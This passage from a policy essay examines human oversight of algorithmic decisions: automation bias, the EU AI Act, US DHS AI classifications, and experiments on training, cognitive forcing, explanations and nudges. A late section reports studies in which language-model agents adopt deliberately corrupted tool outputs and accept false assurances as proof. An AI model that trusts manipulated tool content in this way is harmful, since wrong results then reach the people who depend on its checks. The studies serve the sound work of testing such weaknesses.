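The same Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must inform the person, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved. The agency therefore has a reason to call its officer's involvement meaningful, and a claimant who has only a refusal letter can't tell whether it was.

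### Awareness as a legal requirement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates an AI system before anyone uses it on a claim. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding on public benefits, screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

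These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the benefits model and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates. Nobody can yet judge from experience how well Article 14 works.

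*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, points out that the Act's clause on automation bias places the main duty on the provider, although over-reliance also depends on the setting in which people work. The vendor of the benefits model can put a warning on the officer's screen, but only her employer can give her more than ninety seconds per file. The Act requires employers and other deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not directly require them to prevent automation bias.

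Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators could enforce a duty to enable awareness. An inspector can confirm that a warning exists, but would struggle to prove that an officer was unaware of her own bias when she signed a particular refusal. And awareness does not guarantee that people will check the output, as Skitka's flight experiment showed. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

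Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except where the law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. An inspector can check whether two people recorded a confirmation, but will find it harder to establish whether the second person looked at the face or at the first person's answer.

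In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find that the Act also lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long human oversight should last. They warn that explanations and transparency, which are supposed to help overseers, can increase over-reliance.

### Conformity by declaration

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, including benefits, the provider makes this assessment itself. It prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Only some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body.

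A provider can strengthen its legal position by following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system following that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can investigate and rebut this presumption, but until they do, the provider has legal support for its claim that people can oversee the system effectively, even if nobody has watched an officer use it.

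The presumption resembles the one that protected Horizon in the English courts, because a person who doubts the system has to find the evidence against it. But this presumption covers whether a design complies with the Act, not whether any particular output is true. A benefits officer who learns that the software is certified may not notice the difference, and a claimant who objects may also be told that it is certified.

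Self-assessment is defensible because outside inspection is slow and expensive, a standard gives small companies a clear target, and a company that signs a false declaration can face penalties. It works well for a kettle, because an engineer can measure whether the handle gets too hot. A standard for human oversight can just as easily require an override button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. But whether people then catch mistakes depends on their workload, their training and how their managers react to overrides, none of which is part of the product.

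The Act partly addresses this by requiring public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use many high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work. An agency could accurately describe its review procedure without testing whether the procedure corrects any errors, and then ignore the document in its daily work.

### Cover for flawed systems

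Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that this is a general defect of oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, and others required human discretion or meaningful human input. He claims that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. An agency criticized for a tool's errors can answer that a person makes the final decision, even though the errors remain.

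*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews this criticism and describes the evidence as mixed. Attempts to help people catch errors, such as training or displaying the system's confidence, have had inconsistent results. But in some studies operators did identify a system's errors, as the call workers in Allegheny County apparently did when scores were too low.

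Green's first claim is therefore too strong if it means that oversight never works, but his second claim does not depend on that. Even if oversight works with some tools and some staff, a law that mandates it everywhere without evidence that it works will still shield agencies from blame where it fails. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

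A reviewer who cannot prevent errors can still be blamed for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little control over a failure can take the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

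One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts heavily blamed the operators, who did make mistakes but were working with a misleading control room that someone else had designed.

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell when blame is fair. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

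- She has causal power, so that she can change the system or its effects.
- She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and about what she could do.
- She has self-control, including the ability to keep her attention on the task.
- She has fitting intentions, so that she wants to reduce the risk.

They consider the first three together sufficient for moral responsibility. The benefits officer has some causal power, although she must give a reason and involve a supervisor for every override. She has epistemic access to the employer's letter if it is in the file, but not if the agency keeps letters in a separate archive. Her self-control is doubtful when she has forty files left and ninety seconds for each. If she doesn't meet these conditions, her signature lets the public blame someone who could not have prevented the mistake.

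The four conditions are hard to apply because each is a matter of degree. An officer who could have read the letter by staying an hour late has some epistemic access, but the conditions do not settle how much unpaid time a responsible person owes a claimant. Asking whether the conditions were met is still more useful to an investigator than asking who signed.

### What accuracy does not measure

Defenders of oversight can reply that its critics are wrong to judge it by whether it improves accuracy. People may want a human officer involved for other reasons, even if she leaves accuracy unchanged or slightly lowers it.

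One reason is dignity. A claimant may object if a calculation ends her housing support and nobody has considered her circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues make a related argument about empathy, using the example of a student with poor marks. A teacher who talks to the student may discover a learning disability or a need to care for siblings, and can then offer more time or a different type of exam. The conversation might also make the assessment more accurate, but it has value even if it doesn't, because the student has had a chance to explain.

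Another reason is that people should be able to contest a decision even when the model is right. A claimant can do so only if someone can explain the decision, listen to her reasons and change the result. Corrêa and colleagues also stress responsibility. AI has no legal personality and cannot be sued or deterred by punishment, so people must be legally answerable for its effects.

These arguments can justify keeping a reviewer who lowers accuracy from 90 to 89.5 per cent, like the first officer in the earlier example, but they do not justify keeping one who signs without opening the letter. That officer has not considered the claimant's life, cannot give reasons beyond the score and may not meet the conditions for responsibility.

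These aims do not all require the same arrangement. An agency could serve contestability by letting a model decide routine claims and giving experienced officers enough time to hear appeals properly. That would not help the many wrongly refused claimants who never appeal. It may make more sense to hold the director who approved the model responsible for its general error rate, since the officer can answer only for how she handled a file. A rule that requires only "a human" lets the agency put that person wherever it costs least.

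### Recruiters and bankers as overseers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the main things European law expects of them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

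The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in the two countries add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The participants also played a trust game, in which each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The sums stood in for work and the repayments for creditworthiness.

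The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a questionnaire score for motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. In cross-validation, the generic models were right about 91 to 92 per cent of the time and the fair ones 84.5 per cent. The researchers did not check these figures on a separate test set and acknowledge that they may be too high.

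Each professional chose between two applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers told the professionals which type of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

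Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They departed from it so often that participants with AI earned no more than those without it.

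The generic AI still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That conclusion fits the low rate of agreement with the AI, but a small influence in a consistent direction is enough to make an outcome discriminatory. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman in 1,000 equally matched pairs, and without AI they pick the woman 520 times. If a biased AI changes their minds in 50 pairs, always in the man's favour, they will pick the woman 470 times. Women are then chosen less often than men, even though the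 recruiters ignored the AI in most pairs.

An auditor who judged these professionals by their override rate would probably have been reassured, because they often disagreed with the AI. They also knew that it could discriminate and could see how gender affected each grade. Article 14 calls for much the same awareness and the same power to disregard an output, but neither stopped the AI's bias from reaching the result. The warning may still have reduced the bias, but the experiment could not test this because no group used the generic AI without a warning.

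Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. In the main analysis, this influence was about equally strong with a fair AI, a generic AI or none, so participants seem to have added the AI's bias to their own. That gives little support to the researchers' conclusion, which suggests that people followed the generic AI more when it agreed with their preferences. Such a pattern would resemble the selective adherence in the Dutch experiment on teachers.

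The experiment was a hard test for human oversight in one respect, because participants saw only a short list of characteristics for each applicant, all of which the generic AI had already used. They had nothing like the employer's letter. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether its decisions had been right.

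The interviews suggest a further problem that better information would not solve. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. If an employer profits from a biased model, the overseers it employs may not intend to resist the bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

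### Human review at Homeland Security

In the United States, officials are disputing whether human review can exempt a system from safeguards altogether. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines an AI use as "high-impact" when the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such uses before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer appeals. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer.

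The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular tool does not meet the definition. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this for 46 active uses in its January 2026 inventory, which listed another 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department said that the technology only supported decisions.

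One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from Palantir that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers find people. In the tool's inventory entry, DHS justifies the classification on the grounds that the outputs are limited to standardised address data that is not a principal basis for action, and that officers review and validate the outputs before deciding what to do.

The second reason is not sufficient on its own. OMB states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a newer memorandum from the government's personnel office, explains how to apply this. The test is what actually supplies the justification for a decision. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official studies the underlying record and reaches her own conclusion, but it is if officials approve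 outputs without independent review, regardless of the official procedure.

Kupor's memorandum covers only hiring, and OMB's takes precedence if the two conflict, so Kupor's does not bind ICE's enforcement work. It also quotes a footnote from OMB's memorandum under which AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. DHS's first reason may therefore be valid for a tool that only cleans up addresses.

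Whether ELITE is such a tool is disputed. The inventory entry describes its outputs as enriched leads, which officers sort into those worth acting on and then share with other offices. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ICE uses the tool, which gives confidence scores, to identify targets and direct enforcement. Just Security, writing about earlier rules with the same wording, argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main one.

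Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the department's reasoning more broadly. She argues that people who have seen an AI output cannot act as if they had not, so their judgement is never independent of it. Taken literally, this would make almost any information a principal basis for any decision made after seeing it. Her example of border surveillance towers is stronger. The towers' software identifies which moving objects are probably people and alerts agents, who cannot watch the whole border. DHS says the software merely signals the presence of something it was trained to detect, but Froude replies that the alerts determine where armed agents go.

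The disagreement is about whether "basis" means what justifies an action or what caused it. Suppose 10,000 people have deportation orders, and a tool supplies usable addresses for 500 of them. Officers check each order before they visit. The order justifies each arrest, so on Kupor's test the tool may not be a principal basis. Yet the tool largely determined which 500 people officers could visit, and no officer reviewed the other 9,500. The Dutch tax authority's staff were in a similar position, because they examined each family's papers but had no part in choosing the families.

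DHS has classified some of its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, including Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Froude therefore overstates when she writes that DHS has declined to classify these tools that way. But the classification did not immediately bring the safeguards. FedScoop found in January that ICE had been using the app since May 2025 and still had no completed impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process for it.

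The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for meeting the requirements. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. But Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without justification, and removed what it had previously written about safeguards. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa database, and it reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency.

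In September 2026, DHS also changed its own rules on human oversight. Its previous directive required oversight for AI that affected rights or safety and for AI used in significant or final decisions. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the new version requires it only for high-impact uses. DHS can cite human review as a reason why a tool is not high-impact, and the directive then no longer requires that review.

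The directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, civil penalties or denials of benefits. But the chief AI officer can now waive any of its requirements, including these prohibitions, if the waiver is documented and consistent with law and government-wide policy. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* object that waivers don't need approval from anyone outside that office and don't have to expire.

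The department's best evidence that its staff check AI outputs comes from its criminal investigators. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says*, Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at ICE's investigative arm, says his unit needs tools whose outputs it can trace to source documents. Its notes, AI inputs and AI outputs are subject to discovery, the process by which the other side in a court case obtains evidence, so an investigator who accepts a false match may have to explain it to a defence lawyer.

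Hatch contrasted this with the work of colleagues in border protection and the Coast Guard, who have powers that do not require probable cause. If a lead never reaches a courtroom, no defence lawyer will ask how an officer validated it. Outsiders could still judge the claim of human review if DHS published how many of ELITE's leads officers rejected and what they consulted before accepting the rest.

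## What reduces unwarranted deference?

Peter Hatch's investigators have a reason to check an AI output, because a defence lawyer may later ask how they checked it. An agency could try to give its benefits officers a similar reason by telling them they will have to explain their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether such accountability demands change how airline pilots use automation in simulated flights, and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but careful pilots may be more likely to say so.

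The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they expected but that had not been present. An officer who writes her justification after refusing a claim could, in good faith, list evidence she never saw. If managers question her only when she departs from the model, she is safest when she agrees with it, like the Canadian judges who used risk tools to protect themselves. If managers instead asked what she checked, whichever way she decided, they would at least not reward agreement.

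### Training, crews and practice

Training could also warn people about automation bias itself. In a second flight experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Everyone heard that the automated aid could fail. One group also heard that they could verify its directives, and another that they had to. A third group had to verify them too, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

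The students who learned about the errors followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. The short explanation was useful, but the trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. Skitka tested them straight after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the effect would last. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which made no difference.

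None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A plausible reason is that a trained person can check a wrong directive but gets no cue when the aid misses an event. The benefits officer might learn to question a "high risk" banner and still never check a claim without one.

Adding a second crew member did not reduce either type of error. If each student independently missed about 31 per cent of the silent events, both members of a pair would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, but the pairs missed events far more often than that. The co-pilot was supposed to monitor the instruments but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so both crew members had other work competing for their attention. An agency creates much the same arrangement when it adds a second signature without reducing the second officer's caseload.

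*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka found a worthwhile reduction of about a third, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated.

Practice with an aid that sometimes fails may teach people more than a warning does. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. The experimenters told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenters told these students which faults they had detected.

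The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard a warning missed it too, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had practised with failures. The second time, the figures were 22.2 and 18.2 per cent. The warned group had apparently learned from the first failure what the others had learned during practice. The groups were tiny, but the difference at the first failure is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

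The training did not help students catch another kind of mistake. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with about the same proportion in each group. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of each of the aid's main functions.

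For the benefits agency, this means giving new officers some practice files in which the model wrongly flags an honest claim and others in which it misses a forged tenancy agreement. The agency would have to build these files from cases whose correct outcomes it knows, and update them when the model starts to fail in new ways. Bahner and colleagues needed two four-hour sessions per student, but the first taught students to find faults by hand, and the equivalent for a new officer would be part of ordinary job training.

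### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt the automatic acceptance of advice, for example by hiding it until the person has made a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs. Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the pictures.

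Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people. This is how often they picked the right ingredient to remove, or followed the AI, when the AI was wrong:

| Condition | Right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
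|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no strong reason to choose the slowest. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also lower performance or trust.

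Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. People who must give a first answer may be able to do so without thinking hard. For example, an officer with ninety seconds per file could type "refuse" every time and wait for the banner to confirm it.

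Recording an officer's first answer is useful even if it changes nobody's mind, because it shows what the officer would have decided alone. Most of the measures of reliance require this information, and an ordinary case record does not contain it. The agency could ask for a first answer on a random tenth of files, which would take much less time than asking for one on every file.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

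*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explaining an AI's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Designers often hope that explanations will help people spot bad recommendations. The study used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations added nothing to the improvement.

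Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends on effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem herself or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives her no new reason to check.

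Researchers used mazes with four possible exits to test when explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. An AI named one exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In a small maze, finding the exit was about as easy as checking the highlighted path, but in a 50-by-50 grid, following the path was far quicker than searching. Another condition gave the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which are hard to compare with a picture. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

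Explanations had an unusual advantage in the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A fraud model that lists "income consistency: 0.82" gives the officer nothing she can check quickly. With a note reading "payslips from two companies in May, pages 3 and 4", she can turn straight to the relevant pages, and a link to the employer's letter would show her the evidence against the flag. The software would have to find that letter, though, and an explanation that listed only evidence for the flag could make her more likely to accept it when it is wrong.

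Fluent explanations from language models may protect doctors from unwarranted deference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working without AI.

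In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis without the reasoning followed it 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was right. These figures give little support to the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

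Part of the advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it set out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this also removes cases in which the AI's help made the most difference, and the reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. So setting out the reasoning may help, but probably not by making radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

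The list of five had a worse result. Doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but when the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave it as their answer 63.3 to 80.0 per cent of the time. The AI failed on different cases in different formats, so some of the gap may reflect harder cases. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer list of options makes people think more widely.

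### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing any of the options. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the earlier trial of flawed advice, tested one with 72 physicians who had received AI training (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score and colour were based on ratings by three language models from different families.

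The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases. In a clinic where one recommendation in 20 was seriously wrong, the same gain on flawed cases would add less than one point overall, and a few misleading red lights could cancel it out.

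Besides nudging doctors, the traffic light gives them new evidence about which recommendations to doubt. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. Other models could share a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself, since developers train them on similar text. The light would then be green for a wrong recommendation. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how much of the gain remains.

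Hospitals have tested simpler nudges on working staff. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed 24 interventions, of which 19 reported better delivery of care. Nine of the 24 changed a default option. The nudges involved decisions about things like drugs and laboratory tests, not AI advice, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. But the results support a small change at the benefits agency, which could stop preselecting "refuse" and make both answers take the same number of clicks.

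### What an institution can change

Hospitals and courts have tested some ways of introducing a model, but there is much less evidence on how to keep staff checking it afterwards. Expiry dates for approvals, limits on reviewers' caseloads and appeals that trigger a review of the model are mostly proposals, supported by laboratory findings or by the history of institutions that lacked them.

**Local and silent trials.** In a silent trial, a model scores live cases but staff do not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this with the second Epic sepsis model. An institution can use the results to estimate how often the model is wrong on local cases, and therefore how much checking is worthwhile. The trial also records what staff decide without the model. It cannot show how they will behave once they see the scores, so the next step is to display the scores for a random part of the caseload,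 as the Dane County court and MetroHealth did. The drawback is that if the model is good, people whose cases arrive during the silent period do not benefit from it.

Agencies can plant errors in AI outputs to measure how many mistakes officers catch. This may also keep officers checking for longer, because those who check find mistakes more often. If the model is wrong on one file in 100 and the agency adds one planted error per 100, an officer who checks will find mistakes about twice as often. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners report them. This shows that the method is practical, but not that it works for AI advice in an office.

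The agency can learn little about any one officer from a small number of planted errors. Even if a whole team catches 20 of 50, or 40 per cent, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 26 to 54 per cent. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones, and staff may resent the test, especially if managers use it to discipline them. Given Bahner and colleagues' results, the agency would need to plant silent failures as well as wrong flags.

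**Workload limits.** In laboratory studies, complacency depends on people having competing tasks, and pathologists gave an AI's estimate more weight when they had only ten seconds. No comparable experiment has shown what happens when an agency cuts its officers' caseloads. Increasing review time from ninety seconds to five minutes per file would require more than three times as many officer hours. An agency that cannot afford this could use its existing hours to have officers read 30 per cent of the files properly, and acknowledge that software decides the rest, rather than have officers sign every file after a cursory review.

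Reinvestigating an officer's decisions can change her behaviour only if someone tells her the results. The students who had only heard a warning improved sharply after experiencing one failure themselves, but an officer may never learn that her refusal was overturned on appeal. A weekly note about her own reversed decisions would be cheap, but its effect in a benefits office is untested, and one memorable reversal might make her distrust a whole class of correct flags.

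If a model's approval expired after a year, someone would have to present new evidence to keep the model, whereas usually someone has to find evidence to remove it. The approval could also expire when the vendor updates the model or the mix of claims changes. This is still only a proposal, and its obvious weakness is that a busy director could renew the approval as automatically as the officer signs refusals. Requiring new local test results for each renewal would make that harder.

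**Using appeals to correct the model.** Tribunals corrected individual Robodebt debts while the government kept sending the same kind of notice to other people. Suppose the benefits model wrongly refuses 190 claims, and 19 of those claimants appeal and win. Correcting only their cases leaves 171 people without the money they are owed. If the agency notices that 12 of the 19 appeals involve a company that changed its name, it can search for similar refusals, reopen them and correct the labels before it trains another model. Robodebt is good evidence of the harm done without such a procedure, but no trial has measured how well one would work.

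### A second AI as checker

Using a second model avoids the problem of human boredom and costs much less than using a second officer, but the model can still accept false outputs from another system. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the outputs of tools used by 14 language models. The models repeated plausible false content in 68.0 per cent of cases when it came from a web search, 40.1 per cent when it came from another language model summarising documents, and 35.5 per cent when it came from a program that did arithmetic.

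It is reasonable for a model to trust a search result over its own memory when the fact is recent, so Yang and colleagues also looked at questions that each model had answered correctly without the tool. False search results replaced the right answer in 56.4 per cent of those cases. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a corrupted search. Four newer and stronger models, tested on a subset of the search questions, still changed a right answer 33.3 to 40.0 per cent of the time. In some cases, the model's written reasoning contained the correct value, but its final answer gave the false one without a warning.

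Greater capability does not clearly reduce unwarranted deference. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less false content, though not with every tool. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested a different kind of tool, a neural network that classifies items by their connections, and found that more capable language models adopted its output more completely.

Checkers may be most easily misled by a statement that nothing is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely reported that a necessary safety check was present, and others that it was missing. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because models tended to look for the supposedly missing check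 and find it. Skitka's trained students similarly checked more when the aid prompted them to act, but not when it was silent.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that eleven models handled a record containing a spatial impossibility and none challenged it. One model called a verification tool that did not test for such problems, then treated the tool's approval as proof that the record was consistent. An officer makes the same mistake if she takes "approved by the agency" to mean that someone tested the model on claims like the one in front of her.

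The evidence on remedies is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, instructions to verify tool outputs reduced the adoption of false content with all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the outputs were right. Liu and Gao found that their best instruction failed when they repeated the test on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and then showing the main model which notes had failed worked better. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and about half that for another, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

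An agency could give a second model the claimant's file without the first model's score. Suppose the first model recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and the second model is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the second model will disagree with 90 of the wrong refusals and 90 of the right ones. Officers could then read those 180 files carefully instead of skimming all 1,000.

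Now suppose the models share 60 of the 100 errors, perhaps because both learned from the same old labels. The second model would catch about 36 of the other 40, and 64 wrong refusals would go through with both models agreeing. Officers would read about 126 files, which takes ten and a half hours at five minutes each, compared with more than 83 hours for all 1,000. This uses their time well as long as nobody treats the models' agreement on the remaining files as proof. The agency would still have to reinvestigate a random sample of those files.

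### Too many overrides

Almost all these measures aim to make people reject more wrong outputs, but they can also make people reject right ones. In the meal experiment, forcing greatly improved answers when the AI was wrong, yet people chose the right ingredient about equally often overall, 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so by a rough calculation from averages, accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. This suggests that forcing lost nearly as many correct answers as it gained.

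Skitka's report gives the number of wrong directives that students followed, but does not show whether the trained students also ignored more of the right ones.

The earlier formula for useful overrides helps compare two measures for the first benefits officer, who reviews 1,000 refusals, 900 of them correct. A general warning might make her suspicious of every flag, while a link to the employer's letter might help her tell good flags from bad. In the invented figures below, each measure raises the share of mistakes she catches from 40 to 55 per cent.

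| Measure | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| General warning | 55 | 81 | 87.4% |
| Link to the letter | 55 | 27 | 92.8% |

The agency might still prefer the general warning to no measure. The warning corrects 15 more wrongful refusals but adds 36 wrongful payments, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly refusing rent support is at least 2.4 times as bad as wrongly paying it. A test that used only planted errors would give the warning and the link the same score, because officers catch 55 per cent of the mistakes with either. To see the difference, the agency would also have to reinvestigate the refusals that its officers overturned.
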